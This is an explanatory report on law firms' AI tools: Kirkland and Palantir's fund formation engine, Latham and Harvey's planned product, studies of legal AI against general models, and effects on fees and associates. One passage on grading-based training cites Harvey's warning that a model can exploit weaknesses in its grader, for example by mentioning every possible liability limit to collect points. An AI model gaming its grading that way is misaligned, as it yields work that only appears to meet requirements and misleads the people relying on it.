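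A continuation vehicle requires most of the legal work of a new fund and some extra. The manager is on both sides of the sale. If the old fund bought the company for $50 million and the manager now prices it at $150 million, departing investors will ask whether that is too low and new investors will ask whether it is too high. The lawyers have to document how the manager set the price. They also have to check the old promises. If the foundation in the example moves its stake across, it will probably want its gambling right in the new fund, and the insurer that claimed the same right may want it too.

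Kirkland also plans to use its tool on continuation vehicles, according to Private Equity Wire's *Kirkland & Ellis partners with Palantir to develop AI platform*. If the system already holds the old fund's side letters, organised, the lawyers start with much of the checking done.

### What Kirkland's tool does

Kirkland calls the tool its Fund Formation Engine. In a joint release, Kirkland & Ellis (2026) and Palantir say it is "designed to support" fund documentation, "investor solutions", side letter drafting, obligation tracking, closing commitments and ongoing compliance. They don't define "investor solutions", but *5 Key Takeaways From Kirkland's Fund Formation Engine* (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026) mentions tailored solutions to investors' requests, so the term probably covers answers to investors' comments.

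The list runs from the first draft to the end of the fund's life, and the MFN process is the only step from the example missing from it. Kirkland may count that process under another heading, since it would be odd to build a system around side letters and leave out the most tedious work lawyers do with them.

Erica Berthou, the Kirkland partner who demonstrated the tool, said that a "specialized agent" handles each step of the drafting. An agent here is a language model with a particular job and the software it needs to carry it out. Berthou described four of them, according to a partial transcript in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kirkland & Ellis partner Erica Berthou demos firm’s AI engine for private equity* (2026). Suppose the insurer asks for its accounts within 30 days instead of 45. The work might then go like this:

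1. One agent looks through investors' past comments and senior partners' earlier work for how Kirkland has handled similar requests.
2. Another takes suitable wording from the firm's model documents.
3. A third drafts the new provision.
4. The fourth revises the draft as feedback comes in.

The insurer's request is an invented example, and Berthou's account was too short to show how the agents pass work to each other or when a lawyer has to approve it. If Kirkland's lawyers can see what each agent produced, dividing the work helps them tell whether a bad draft came from the wrong precedent or from poor drafting based on the right one.

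Kirkland says that the tool handles drafting, analysis and synthesis in minutes instead of days. That is plausible for the time the software takes to produce a draft, since general models write quickly. A lawyer saves less time than that suggests, because someone has to check the draft. In a hypothetical example, if a lawyer needs ten hours to draft a difficult side letter, and the tool drafts it in five minutes but checking takes four hours, the saving is about six hours. Kirkland has not published how long checking takes.

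The firm also says the engine gets smarter every time its lawyers use it. The simplest way to achieve this would be to add each new comment and agreed term to the collection that the first agent searches. Kirkland could also fine-tune a model on its lawyers' corrections. Artificial Lawyer's *Kirkland + Palantir Partner For PE Platform* (2026) predicts that the firm will fine-tune open-source models, but Kirkland hasn't confirmed that the fund tool works this way.

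### How Palantir's platform links the records

Palantir's AI Platform (AIP) connects language models to a customer's data and to the software its staff use. The part most useful for fund formation is the "Ontology", which Palantir describes, in a passage quoted by Artificial Lawyer, as a layer that "maps disjointed tables into real-world concepts". Palantir's examples are customers, shipments and facilities. The Ontology also connects these concepts to the customer's rules and to actions that staff can take.

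At a law firm, the concepts would include funds, investors, side letters, terms and obligations. Kirkland and Palantir say only that their system links funds, obligations, transaction history and what they call "market technology". For the invented fund, a plausible version would have one record for the foundation, linked to its $50 million commitment and its side letter. The side letter would link to the gambling term, and the term to an obligation to ask the foundation before the fund buys a gambling company. When the manager proposes the casino, the software could follow the links from the fund to that obligation and warn the lawyers, even if none of them remembers the letter a colleague negotiated six years earlier.

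The same links would work for MFN claims. To find the terms the insurer may claim, the software would select every term given to investors that committed $100 million or less, then remove the exceptions. This is an ordinary database search and doesn't need a language model.

The language model does the earlier and harder job of turning the wording of each letter into records. It has to identify the investor, the subject of the term and any exception that applies, and a mistake here affects every later step. If the model wrongly recorded that the foundation got its gambling right because it is a charity, the search would treat the term as an exception and leave it out. The insurer would never see a term it was entitled to claim, and the manager would unknowingly break its contract.

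AIP helps with errors by letting customers log actions, compare several models on the same task, and make a model's output follow a fixed format. A fixed format guarantees that the "exception" box contains a yes or a no, but a lawyer or a good test is still needed to check whether the answer is right.

Artificial Lawyer is less impressed by the vocabulary and remarks that "playbook" is a plainer word for a digital model of a firm's working methods. That word fits the rules, since a playbook could tell a lawyer how to respond to a request for faster accounts. But it couldn't list which of 60 investors already have them, and tracking promises depends on that list.

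### What Kirkland has and hasn't shown

It is not clear how much of the tool was in use when Kirkland launched it. Palantir advertised its customers' demonstrations at the conference as showing its software "in production", meaning in real use, but Berthou said in the joint release that "we are building" the engine. Some parts were probably working and others still to come. Kirkland and Palantir say the tool will serve more than 1,000 lawyers who support the investment funds group, but Kirkland hasn't said how many of them use it, or on how many funds.

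The firm has enough material to fill it. Kirkland says it has more than a thousand fund formation clients and handles thousands of investor comments. It worked on funds that had raised or were aiming to raise nearly $500 billion in 2025, though managers often miss their targets. The firm isn't new to automating this work, but its earlier software for fund documents, like that of other firms, did not use generative AI, according to Private Equity Wire.

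Kirkland also calls the tool unique in the market. Global Legal Post's *Kirkland co-builds AI platform with tech firm Palantir* reports Berthou's argument that off-the-shelf products can't connect the many parts of a transaction, and that they serve a "common denominator" because their makers trained them on widely available knowledge. But other firms already had software for the separate steps. In August 2025, Goodwin (2025) announced that it would use ProVision, which extracts terms from side letters, compiles them into a master document and speeds up the MFN process. Ropes & Gray helped develop ProVision and also uses it. SwiftLaw, a start-up that presented at Stanford in February 2026, drafts all three core documents from a questionnaire, also in minutes. Kirkland's advantage over them may be a single system that covers all the steps and draws on the firm's own past negotiations.

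Kirkland spoke to many technology companies before choosing Palantir, and Berthou cited data security, track record and talent as the reasons. Palantir's work for American immigration authorities has made it controversial, and Berthou said the firm was "mindful" of the news coverage. According to Private Equity Wire, the outside companies will have no access to confidential client data. A supplier can provide software without seeing the customer's data, for instance if the software runs on computers the customer controls and the supplier's engineers test it on made-up documents. Kirkland hasn't explained its own arrangement.

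Keeping clients' information apart inside the firm is a separate problem. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Showcases Fund Formation Engine at Palantir’s AIPCon 10* quotes Berthou as saying that the tool had to respect client confidences and "ethical walls", which stop lawyers on one matter from seeing the files of another. Pooling the firm's experience in one tool makes this harder, and the firm has not disclosed how much of one client's negotiations the software can use for the next client.

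### What Latham and Harvey plan

Latham & Watkins (2026) said it was collaborating with Harvey "to develop" an AI-enabled fund formation solution. It announced this plan nearly five months after Kirkland gave a live demonstration.

Latham's chief information officer, Rene Mendoza, told Lewallen that the result will be a separate Harvey product combining several tools, including agents, project management, document analysis and process automation. In fund formation, document analysis could sort investors' comments and extract terms from side letters, agents could draft replies, project management could show which investors still have to sign, and process automation could send out the MFN forms. This is a guess from the tools' names, and Latham and Harvey may divide the work differently. They have not said whether the product will track promises after the fund closes or cover continuation vehicles.

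Harvey (2025) announced in August 2025 that Latham had bought a licence for the whole firm, which then had more than 3,600 lawyers. Latham could therefore add a new fund product to the Harvey tools its lawyers already use.

Latham is also Harvey's law firm. It advised Harvey when the company raised $550 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Latham & Watkins, 2026). In November, Lewallen (2026) reported in *Harvey held preliminary meetings with Latham advisors over potential listing* that the company had begun talking to Latham about going public. A listing on that scale would bring Latham large fees. Latham may still have chosen a good partner, but other firms should be careful about treating its choice as independent evidence that Harvey's product is the best one.

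Harvey may bring some knowledge of the managers' side. In July it bought Benchmark, whose software helps asset managers apply lessons from past deals to new ones. Latham & Watkins (2026) also advised on the purchase. Benchmark's founders and their team were to join Harvey's product and engineering staff, but neither Harvey nor Latham has said that the Benchmark team will work on the fund product.

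### Who owns, sells and builds each tool

| | Kirkland and Palantir | Latham and Harvey |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Launched and demonstrated on 4 June 2026 | Development announced on 27 October 2026 |
| Owner | Kirkland, though probably not of the Palantir platform underneath | Undisclosed, but the product will be part of Harvey's range |
| Who may sell it | Palantir may not, and Kirkland has announced no plan to | Latham and Harvey leave open later sales to other firms |
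| Engineers | Palantir's and Kirkland's, in undisclosed proportions | Harvey's, working with Latham's lawyers |
| Public test results | None | None |

Latham and Harvey have said much less about rights than Kirkland, which calls its new platforms "Kirkland-owned". Harvey would normally own the software in its product range, but Latham could have negotiated a share of the sales, a period of exclusive use, or ownership of whatever its lawyers contribute.

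Kirkland can afford exclusivity because it does so much fund formation work. If a fund formation tool cost $20 million to build, Kirkland would have to recover about $20,000 from each of its thousand or so fund clients. A firm with 50 such clients would have to recover $400,000 from each, and would do much better to buy a product from Harvey. Harvey can spread the cost even more widely because it has more than 3,000 customers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*). Most of them probably never set up a fund, but Harvey needs only a few dozen that do.

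Latham is big enough to have built its own system, as Kirkland did, so size doesn't explain its decision to work on a product for sale. It presumably pays less than it would to build alone, and it gets a say in the design, but its competitors may end up using the result. How much that hurts Latham depends on what the product includes. If Harvey sells only the sequence of steps and the empty records for investors and terms, each firm has to add its own documents, and Latham keeps its knowledge of what investors have accepted in the past. If the product comes with Latham's model documents and negotiating positions, Latham is helping its rivals catch up. The first version seems more likely to me, partly because client confidentiality would make the second difficult.

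Other firms have taken an approach between the two. A week before Kirkland's launch, the American firm Fried Frank introduced a fund formation tool built in-house on OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kirkland, Palantir Launch AI Tool Targeting Fund Formation Work* (2026). Bloomberg Law later reported that Fried Frank is considering letting clients use it. Fund managers might like that, since they have to keep the promises in the side letters long after the lawyers finish their work.

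This evidence doesn't show which tool works better. Harvey has its own benchmark for legal agents, but neither partnership has published results for fund formation. Outsiders could learn a lot from a fairly simple test. A firm could take a finished fund with 60 side letters, where its lawyers have already worked out which investors may claim which terms, run the software without the answers, and count the terms it missed and the terms it wrongly offered. The firm should score the two errors separately, because missing a term can put the manager in breach of contract, while wrongly offering one gives an investor something it had no right to. The firm should also record how long its lawyers spent checking the output, and repeat the test with a general model that has the same letters but none of the custom software. Kirkland has plenty of finished funds to use, and may well have run such a test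 privately.

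## What a firm's own documents add to a general AI model

Kirkland's spending and the bids for Weil both depend on the belief that an AI system does better legal work with one firm's documents than without them. Hardly anyone has tested this. Most of the studies that people cite in its favour test easier claims, either that lawyers work better with AI than without it or that AI products made for lawyers beat general models. Both claims could be true even if a firm's own files added nothing.

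### One clause, four methods

In an invented example, a hospital is buying patient-record software for $1 million a year. The supplier's draft contract caps its liability for a data leak at one year's fees. The hospital's law firm has negotiated dozens of similar contracts and knows this cap is too low. It could pass that experience on to a general model in four ways.

The firm could use retrieval. Its software splits the past contracts into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a lawyer asks how to respond to the supplier, the software converts the question in the same way and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest. If it finds 30 liability clauses, and 18 of them limit liability to three years' fees, the model drafts a clause with that limit and cites the contracts it used so that the lawyer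 can check them. Harvey, which sells a product for this kind of search, gives the example of a lawyer who asks for all the indemnity provisions (promises to cover another party's losses) in the firm's relevant deals from the last 24 months.

Retrieval is fairly cheap to start, and a firm can add a new contract on the day the parties sign it. Harvard JOLT's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)* contrasts this with the expense of retraining a model. But the firm needs files in decent order, and it pays for the model to read the retrieved passages for every question. The search can also miss relevant documents. If the same supplier accepted a five-year limit last spring and the software doesn't find that contract, the model will draft without taking it into account.

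With a playbook, the firm skips the search. The model receives the supplier's draft and the partners' instructions, which set three years' fees as the lowest acceptable limit. It writes a replacement for the draft's one-year limit. If the supplier then offers two years, the model refers the offer to a partner. Blockchain News describes a similar task in a test that Harvey published, in which an AI agent has to accept, negotiate or escalate each change the other side made to a services contract.

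A playbook requires little besides the lawyers' time, and a partner could write the rule for this clause in ten minutes. But a short rule leaves out the exceptions. For example, if the supplier is a start-up with $500,000 in the bank, its promise to pay $3 million is worth little, and an experienced lawyer would ask it to buy insurance.

For fine-tuning, the firm collects several thousand examples, each pairing a supplier's draft with the reply its lawyers sent. A training program compares the model's reply with the lawyers' reply and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the lawyers' wording more likely. After enough examples, the model proposes a three-year limit in the firm's usual language without seeing a playbook or a past contract. The firm needs engineers, computer chips and many consistent examples to do this. The fine-tuned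 model also can't reliably cite the contract behind its wording, may get worse at other work, and reproduces the firm's bad compromises along with the good ones.

Lawyers can also grade the model's work instead of writing a perfect reply for it to copy. They list what any good reply must do: identify the one-year limit, propose at least three years, leave liability unlimited for deliberate wrongdoing, and keep the clauses that the hospital has already agreed. The model then writes, say, eight replies. If one meets all four requirements and the rest meet two, the training program adjusts the weights to make replies like the good one more likely, which is a form of reinforcement learning. Training can involve thousands of replies, so another AI model usually checks them against the lawyers' lists.

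Writing a good list takes time and money, because a clause can read well and still be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026), which proposes a way to grade AI drafts of 22 types of clause, gives the example of a privacy clause that fails to separate the duties of a company that controls personal data from those of a company that only processes it. In the hospital's contract, that mistake would make it unclear who has to do what after a leak. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent with Applied Compute* warns that a capable model can exploit weaknesses in the grading during training. If the list gave a point for any mention of a three-year limit, for instance, training might produce a model that mentions every possible limit in every reply. A firm that never trains a model can still use the lists to compare models.

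### Harvey's case-law model

Harvey has tried most of these methods and changed direction twice. At first, its founders wanted a model that could answer a client's question about American case law and cite its sources. According to OpenAI's *Harvey*, they began with ordinary fine-tuning and retrieval. Retrieval could handle simple questions, but a litigator wants cases that support a particular argument, which are much harder to find. LawSites' *Harvey AI to Move Out of Early Access Phase* (2024) also reports that Harvey found neither method sufficient.

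Harvey and OpenAI therefore built a custom version of GPT-4. They added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data (a token is a word or part of one), starting with Delaware case law and then expanding to the rest of the country's. They then showed lawyers at ten large firms answers from the custom model and GPT-4 side by side. The lawyers preferred the custom model's answers 97% of the time, usually because they were longer and more complete.

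That result is lopsided, but court decisions are public, so it is not evidence about any firm's private files. It also measured a lead over only one general model at one moment. In 2024 Harvey published a broader test, BigLaw Bench, which scores how much of a lawyer-quality piece of work a model produces. Harvey reported that its own models scored 74%, ahead of all the leading general models. According to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026), the general models scored about 60% at the time, and their successors have since reached about 90%.

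By May 2025, Harvey's original system had lost its lead. Harvey (2025) reported then that seven models beat it on BigLaw Bench, and the company added models from Anthropic and Google to its product. Harvey tested the seven inside its own software, so that comparison alone doesn't show how well they would do without it. The later figure of 90% is for the general models on their own.

Harvey's figures don't separate the effect of the case-law training from that of the rest of its system. Harvey's own explanation for the reversal, that general models had become better at legal reasoning, is the most likely one. Training a model on extra case law gave little protection from competitors, because any AI company can get the same court decisions. So fine-tuning on public legal text can improve a model, but a newer general model may soon give everyone the same improvement.

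### Why Harvey went back to training

General models were scoring near 90% on BigLaw Bench, so Harvey needed a harder test. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes tasks that resemble assignments at a large firm. The agent gets an instruction and a client's folder of documents, and has to produce work for review. The benchmark (LAB) has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of law. An agent completes a task only if its work meets every requirement on an expert's list. Three weeks later, in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, Harvey reported that the leading general models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks.

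A low rate of meeting every requirement is less bad than it sounds, because Harvey's tasks have around 50 requirements each. A model that met each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 50 only about 8% of the time, but a lawyer would typically have just two or three things to fix.

In August 2026 Harvey announced Tenet, a model it had trained by the grading method. Harvey started from Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and trained it on about 1,750 tasks similar to those in LAB. The model made eight attempts at each task, and another model scored them against the lists of requirements. The training used about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months. At an assumed rental price of $5 per chip per hour, the chips would cost about $1.1 million, not counting pay for the experts who worked on the tasks.

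Tenet completed almost twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 on the part of LAB that Harvey kept out of training, a gain of nine percentage points. The size of the gain is approximate, because Harvey measured Tenet's score itself but took Kimi K3's from the testing company Vals AI, which runs LAB slightly differently. On a separate set of 50 contract tasks, the gain was two points, or one extra task.

Tenet seems to have learned more about carrying out long assignments than about law. Its score on a set of hard professional questions in law and finance rose only from 36.0% to 36.8%. Harvey saw something similar when it trained a different model for due diligence, which involves searching a company's documents for problems before a deal. That model's score rose from 46.1% to 60.1%, mostly because it learned to hand more of the reading to helper agents.

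The gains from training were uneven in a smaller Japanese project. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) reports tests on model contracts published by Japanese government bodies. After legal training, the AI model found 24% of the points on a contract review checklist, compared with 27% for the general model it started from. The tests drew on only twelve contracts, so the drop may be chance. Further training on contracts raised its score for drafting whole contracts to 83%, the best of the open models tested, but did not improve its review. Learning to write a contract in the right form may be easier than learning to notice what is missing from someone else's.

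Harvey used no customer data in any of this. Mercor, a company that hires specialists to produce training data, helped it get much of its expert material. So lawyers' grading seems to improve a model, but the lawyers needn't belong to one firm, and a start-up with no archive can pay for their grading. Kirkland, with about 250 lawyers on its project, could add the standards its own partners apply.

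Harvey also still uses general models. OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how Harvey drafts with that model and gives it law firm documents and other material as context. By contrast, the 2024 approach was meant to put the knowledge into the model beforehand.

### Trials with law students

Good evidence shows that AI helps people do legal work, though most of it comes from studies of students. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial, in which law students did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. The students worked much faster with it, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

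Daniel Schwarcz and other researchers tested newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students each did six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview (a model that reasons before it answers) and two with Vincent AI (a product that retrieves legal sources). The researchers randomised which tool each student used for which task.

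Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. Schwarcz and colleagues put the productivity gains at 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent. According to *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a release from Vincent's maker, vLex, students who used Vincent also produced fewer invented facts than those who used o1-preview, and even than those who worked without AI.

This trial comes closest to a controlled test of retrieval, but it can't isolate what the retrieved documents contributed, because Vincent and o1-preview differ in other ways too. Vincent drew on a legal publisher's library rather than one firm's contracts. The tools were also less effective for transactional work, where Kirkland's platform has started.

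In a later trial with about 100 students, recent AI tools raised overall performance by nearly 60%. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that early use of AI did not reduce the students' later understanding of the legal principles. Experienced lawyers may gain less, since the weakest students benefited most in the GPT-4 trial.

### Legal products against general models

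There is less evidence that legal products beat general models. Vals AI published two reports in 2025. For the first, in February, it tested four legal products on seven tasks, including summarizing documents and redlining (marking changes to a contract). Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) lists no general model among the tools, so the Vals report couldn't settle the question.

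For its October report, Vals AI put 200 questions about American law to a general AI model, ChatGPT, and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. All four scored within four points of one another and ahead of the lawyers who answered the same questions. The legal products did slightly better overall than ChatGPT. On accuracy, Alexi scored 80% and the lawyers 71%.

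The Vals AI benchmark did not include results from the companies with the largest legal libraries. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew before publication, according to Legaltech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Their products might or might not have beaten ChatGPT by more than the tested products did.

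Thomson Reuters has since published its own study. Chen, Parker and colleagues, in *Thomson*, trained an open-weight general model partly on the company's private collection and connected it to legal databases and a news search. Professionals then wrote 3,035 requests of the kind they would make at work, of which 2,009 were legal. They compared Thomson's answers with those of general models that could search the web, without knowing which was which. The researchers also compared the full Thomson system with versions of itself that lacked some of its parts. The results for the legal requests were:

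| Full Thomson system against | Thomson preferred | No preference | Alternative preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64% | 9% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 8% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Thomson with news search only | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| Thomson as a model only | 41% | 19% | 40% |

Thomson Reuters was testing its own product, but the test is the best evidence so far that a legal system can beat current general models. The experts rated the answers about equal for legal soundness and preferred Thomson Reuters's mainly because they were more complete and useful.

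The last two rows are puzzling because Thomson did much worse without its legal databases when it still had a news search, but no worse as a model alone. Perhaps a model with only a news search relies on news stories when its training would be a better source. Either way, the 57% may overstate what the databases contribute.

The study also has little bearing on contracts, because drafting made up only 6% of the legal requests. On a separate test of contract understanding, Thomson scored 71.0%, compared with 68.4% for the model it started from and 77.2% for Kimi K3. Competitors can freely use the court decisions and company filings in the company's collection, but not its practical guidance.

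Chen and his co-authors also found it hard to put private text into a model. Light training on the company's documents left the finished models no better than one that had skipped this step, while heavy training damaged the model's general abilities. But when they blended the heavily trained model's weights with those of the earlier version, then gave the result the usual further training, it did better on both specialist and general tasks.

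The final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing. The whole programme cost about $40 million, most of which went on research, infrastructure and experiments that the company can reuse. Kirkland's $500 million would cover that several times over, but a firm that budgets only for the final run will have far too little money.

### Searching one firm's files

Harvey has built a test that looks more like Kirkland's problem. Pereyra and Grupen (2026), in *LAB*, describe an invented law firm, Calderwood & Harkness, with 46 clients, 266 matters and 9,288 files. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 access to the files and set them 250 tasks, such as finding precedents or working out a client's usual preferences.

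The models mostly reasoned correctly about the documents they found, but they met only about half the requirements because they stopped searching too soon. When a task called for a long list of matters or documents, neither model found them all. If the hospital's lawyers asked for every contract in which their firm had accepted less than three years' fees, an agent like this might find nine out of 17. A lawyer who didn't know about the other eight could easily misjudge what the firm usually accepts.

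Harvey and the start-up Engram then trained a small model to study the files in advance. The model wrote structured notes on them, and training stored some of their content in its weights. The trained model met over 15% more of the requirements and performed about as well as the leading general models, at roughly a tenth of the cost per question. Training on a firm's files can therefore make searching them much cheaper, but it is still unclear whether it can produce better results than a general model.

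Neither experiment tested whether the files improve a firm's legal work. The questions were about the files, so no model could have answered them from public sources. A proper test would give the same model the same assignments twice, once with a firm's private contracts and once with public ones. Lawyers from outside the firm would grade the results blind, since its own lawyers may prefer whatever sounds like their house style. No one appears to have published such a test, though it wouldn't be hard to run, because American listed companies have to file many of their important contracts publicly.

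### What private files could add

A firm's negotiation drafts can show what a signed contract leaves out. Public contracts might show that the hospital's supplier usually agrees to a liability limit of two years' fees. The firm's drafts might show that the supplier agreed to three years' fees in five of the six negotiations where the customer accepted a longer term. If the hospital is willing to accept a longer term, knowing this could help it get an extra $1 million of cover.

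Hardly any public material exists for some kinds of legal work. Fund managers rarely publish their side letters, for example, so a firm's private files are more likely to give it an advantage in fund formation than in ordinary software contracts.

Lawyers' grades are valuable for a different reason. When a partner explains why she rejected a draft, she records a judgement that may never appear in a contract. Harvey's *The Fundamentals of Legal Knowledge Management for Lawyers* (2026) gives the example of a senior partner who knows which clause the regulator will object to, and argues that AI is only as good as the knowledge it works from. Harvey sells tools for managing such knowledge, and its argument goes too far, because ChatGPT beat the lawyers in the Vals test without any firm's private knowledge. But the questions in that test were about published law and didn't depend on how one regulator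 or supplier behaves.

### Why they might add little

Much of what a firm has on file is old. Thomson Reuters' *Fiduciary standards for legal agentic memory systems* warns that a system can reuse a position from six months ago even though a court has since overruled the case it relied on. The files can also contradict one another. One partner may always insist on unlimited liability for data leaks, while another thinks this wastes a week and annoys the supplier. With retrieval, a lawyer can see both approaches and choose, whereas a model fine-tuned on both partners' contracts may produce a compromise that neither would defend.

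A firm's documents often leave out the reasons for a decision. Suppose the firm once let another hospital accept a limit of one year's fees because the hospital's old software was failing and it needed the new system by Monday. The contract records the limit but not the emergency, so an AI system may treat it as evidence that one year is acceptable. Kirkland can still ask the partner what happened, but a buyer of Weil's files may have nobody to ask.

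A general model may also draft the same clause without the firm's documents. If it would have proposed three years' fees anyway, the firm's 30 contracts reassure the lawyer but don't change the draft. Harvey's experience with case law suggests that this will become true of more and more clauses.

But better general models will also make better use of private files. The agents at Calderwood & Harkness failed mainly because they stopped searching too soon, and a later model may not do that. A firm that keeps its contracts in good order, records the reasons for unusual terms and uses retrieval would benefit as soon as it switched models, with no retraining.

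## What AI does to legal fees and junior lawyers

If AI saves lawyers time, a firm that bills by the hour has fewer hours to bill. Kirkland is spending $500 million on a platform that could reduce what it bills clients, so the return depends partly on how the firm charges. It also depends on what happens to associates, who work many of the hours that AI can save.

### An invented matter, before and after AI

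Suppose a matter (one assignment for one client) takes 1,000 hours. The firm charges $1,000 an hour and spends $400 an hour on salaries, offices and other costs. An AI system then cuts the hours by 30%. All these numbers are invented.

| | Client pays | Firm's costs | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly billing, no AI | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Hourly billing with AI | $700,000 | $280,000 | $420,000 |
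| Fixed fee of $900,000 with AI | $900,000 | $280,000 | $620,000 |
| Fixed fee of $700,000 with AI | $700,000 | $280,000 | $420,000 |

Under hourly billing, the firm loses $180,000 of profit by working faster. With a fixed fee, the client and the firm agree on a price in advance, and the firm keeps whatever it saves. At a fixed fee of $900,000, the client saves $100,000 and the firm makes $20,000 more than it did without AI, before paying for the AI. If the AI costs the same share of revenue as Kirkland's platform, it would cost roughly $11,000 to $14,000 for this matter, and the firm would still make slightly more than it did without AI.

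But the client can guess that the work now takes less time. If it bargains the fee down to $700,000, it saves $300,000 and the firm makes a profit of $420,000, the same as under hourly billing. To make what it used to, the firm needs a fee of at least $880,000, plus the cost of the AI. Whether it can get that depends largely on what its rivals would charge. If every firm can cut the hours by 30% with a product like Harvey, one of them will probably offer to do the work for less. A firm whose own system cuts the hours by 40% would make $40,000 more than those rivals at the same price, which is one argument for building a platform that they can't buy.

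Even a fixed fee of $700,000 leaves a firm worse off than hourly billing if the work takes longer than expected. If the other side fights every clause and the work takes 900 hours, the firm makes a profit of $540,000 billing by the hour but only $340,000 with the fixed fee. Firms that quote fixed fees therefore need to know how long similar matters took. The consultant Blane Prescott told Maloney (2026), in *These Am Law Firms Lead the Way on AFAs*, that firms often used to set such fees on gut feeling and now have better data from past matters. A firm's old time records can be worth money for setting fees even if they never improve its drafts.

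The table assumes that costs fall with the hours, but associates earn salaries. If the firm has no other work for the associates whose 300 hours are no longer needed, its costs stay at $400,000 and its profit under hourly billing drops to $300,000. If they spend the time on another client's matter at the same rate, the firm makes $600,000 again. If costs did fall with the hours, to $280,000, the firm could also make $600,000 from the 700 hours alone by raising its rate 26%, to about $1,257 an hour.

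### Rates are still rising

Large firms have recently raised their rates by that much. The average hourly rate for associates at the largest American firms reached $798 in 2026, up 33% since 2023, and partners' rates rose 29%, according to figures from the legal technology company Persuit in eDiscovery Today's *Wall Street Banks Challenge the Billable Hour Model* (2026). Some of that money went to higher pay. But Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026) found that profit at the average firm grew 13% in 2025, when rates rose 7.3% and inflation was around 3%.

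Harris argues in *From 40 Hours To 4* that firms are making up for the time AI saves with higher rates, wider assignments and more matters. That is probably partly right, but rates were already rising faster than inflation before AI could do much legal work. Firms also don't seem to be using AI to justify the increases. Thomson Reuters found that law firm leaders were more worried about proving that their firms are still worth what they already charge.

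Clients have mostly saved money by moving work to cheaper firms. Lawyers at the hundred largest firms had an average standard rate of more than $1,000 an hour in 2025, compared with about $600 at other firms. Clients moved so much work that they paid less per hour on average than in 2024, even though the average firm raised its rates.

Fixed and value-based fees have spread slowly. "Alternative fee arrangements", the lawyers' term for any alternative to hourly billing, brought in an average of 16.4% of revenue at the 200 largest American firms in 2025, up from 14.6% in 2018, according to Maloney. A few firms are far above that, including DLA Piper at 40.9%. Jia's *Beyond the Billable Hour* quotes a Thomson Reuters finding that 90% of legal spending still goes through standard hourly arrangements. The two figures don't quite match, but hourly billing is dominant in both.

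Survey results differ on how much AI has changed law firms' pricing. Almost half of large firms told Citigroup's law firm group that AI had already affected their pricing model. In a survey by the consultancy LawVision, only 11 of 75 firms said they had meaningfully changed their pricing because of AI, though another 26 planned to bring AI into their pricing in 2027. A firm could easily report an effect in the first survey and no meaningful change in the second if clients have started asking about AI but its invoices have barely changed.

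### What clients are asking for

Some of the largest clients began pressing harder for a share of the savings from AI in September 2026. Marginal Revolution's *And it begins…(a good start…)* (2026) quotes a Financial Times article in which Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup said that they wanted a share, or that they had told their law firms so. Adam Meshel, Citigroup's global head of legal, now asks firms bidding for work to explain how much AI is saving them. He expects the cost of each transaction to fall significantly if the hours fall, and thinks a new arrangement will probably be in place within a year.

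Eric Grossman, Morgan Stanley's general counsel, said most of the bank's outside legal work would go through competitive bidding by the end of 2026, with fixed fees or similar arrangements. He called law firms' way of paying their top lawyers "extraordinarily unstable" because it depends on associates billing long hours. The bank will still pay large sums for the best lawyers' judgement, and he thinks firms could stay as profitable by using AI to handle more matters.

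Banks want fixed fees even though hourly billing would pass savings from AI on to them automatically. Helms (2026) makes this point in a blog post, using a ten-hour task that costs $22,000 at $2,200 an hour. If AI cuts the work to two hours, the hourly bill falls to $4,400, while under a fixed fee the firm keeps the difference. But a firm that bills by the hour has little reason to cut its hours. A bank that puts the work out to tender at a fixed price gives each firm a reason to use AI and makes the firms compete over how much of the saving to pass on.

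eDiscovery Today is sceptical of the banks' case and agrees with a comparison to clients in the 1980s demanding a discount because lawyers had replaced typewriters with word processors. The comparison isn't very close. Word processors mostly saved typing, much of which secretaries did, whereas AI does work that clients pay associates to do by the hour.

It is harder to tell how many clients have received a discount. A restructuring partner told 9fin, a financial news service, that questions about AI savings come up "in almost every pitch", but 9fin describes the requests for lower fees as early and hard to quantify. Clients also want different things. At Legalweek, a legal technology conference, Barclay Blair of DLA Piper described clients who ask how AI will meet specific savings targets, and Thomson Reuters reported that other demands at the event contradicted these.

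Law firm leaders interviewed for a study covered by Legal Futures complained of a "double-bind" because clients demand both lower costs through AI and more human oversight of it. In the hypothetical matter, 150 extra hours of checking would cancel half the time saved and, at the $700,000 fixed fee, reduce the firm's profit from $420,000 to $360,000.

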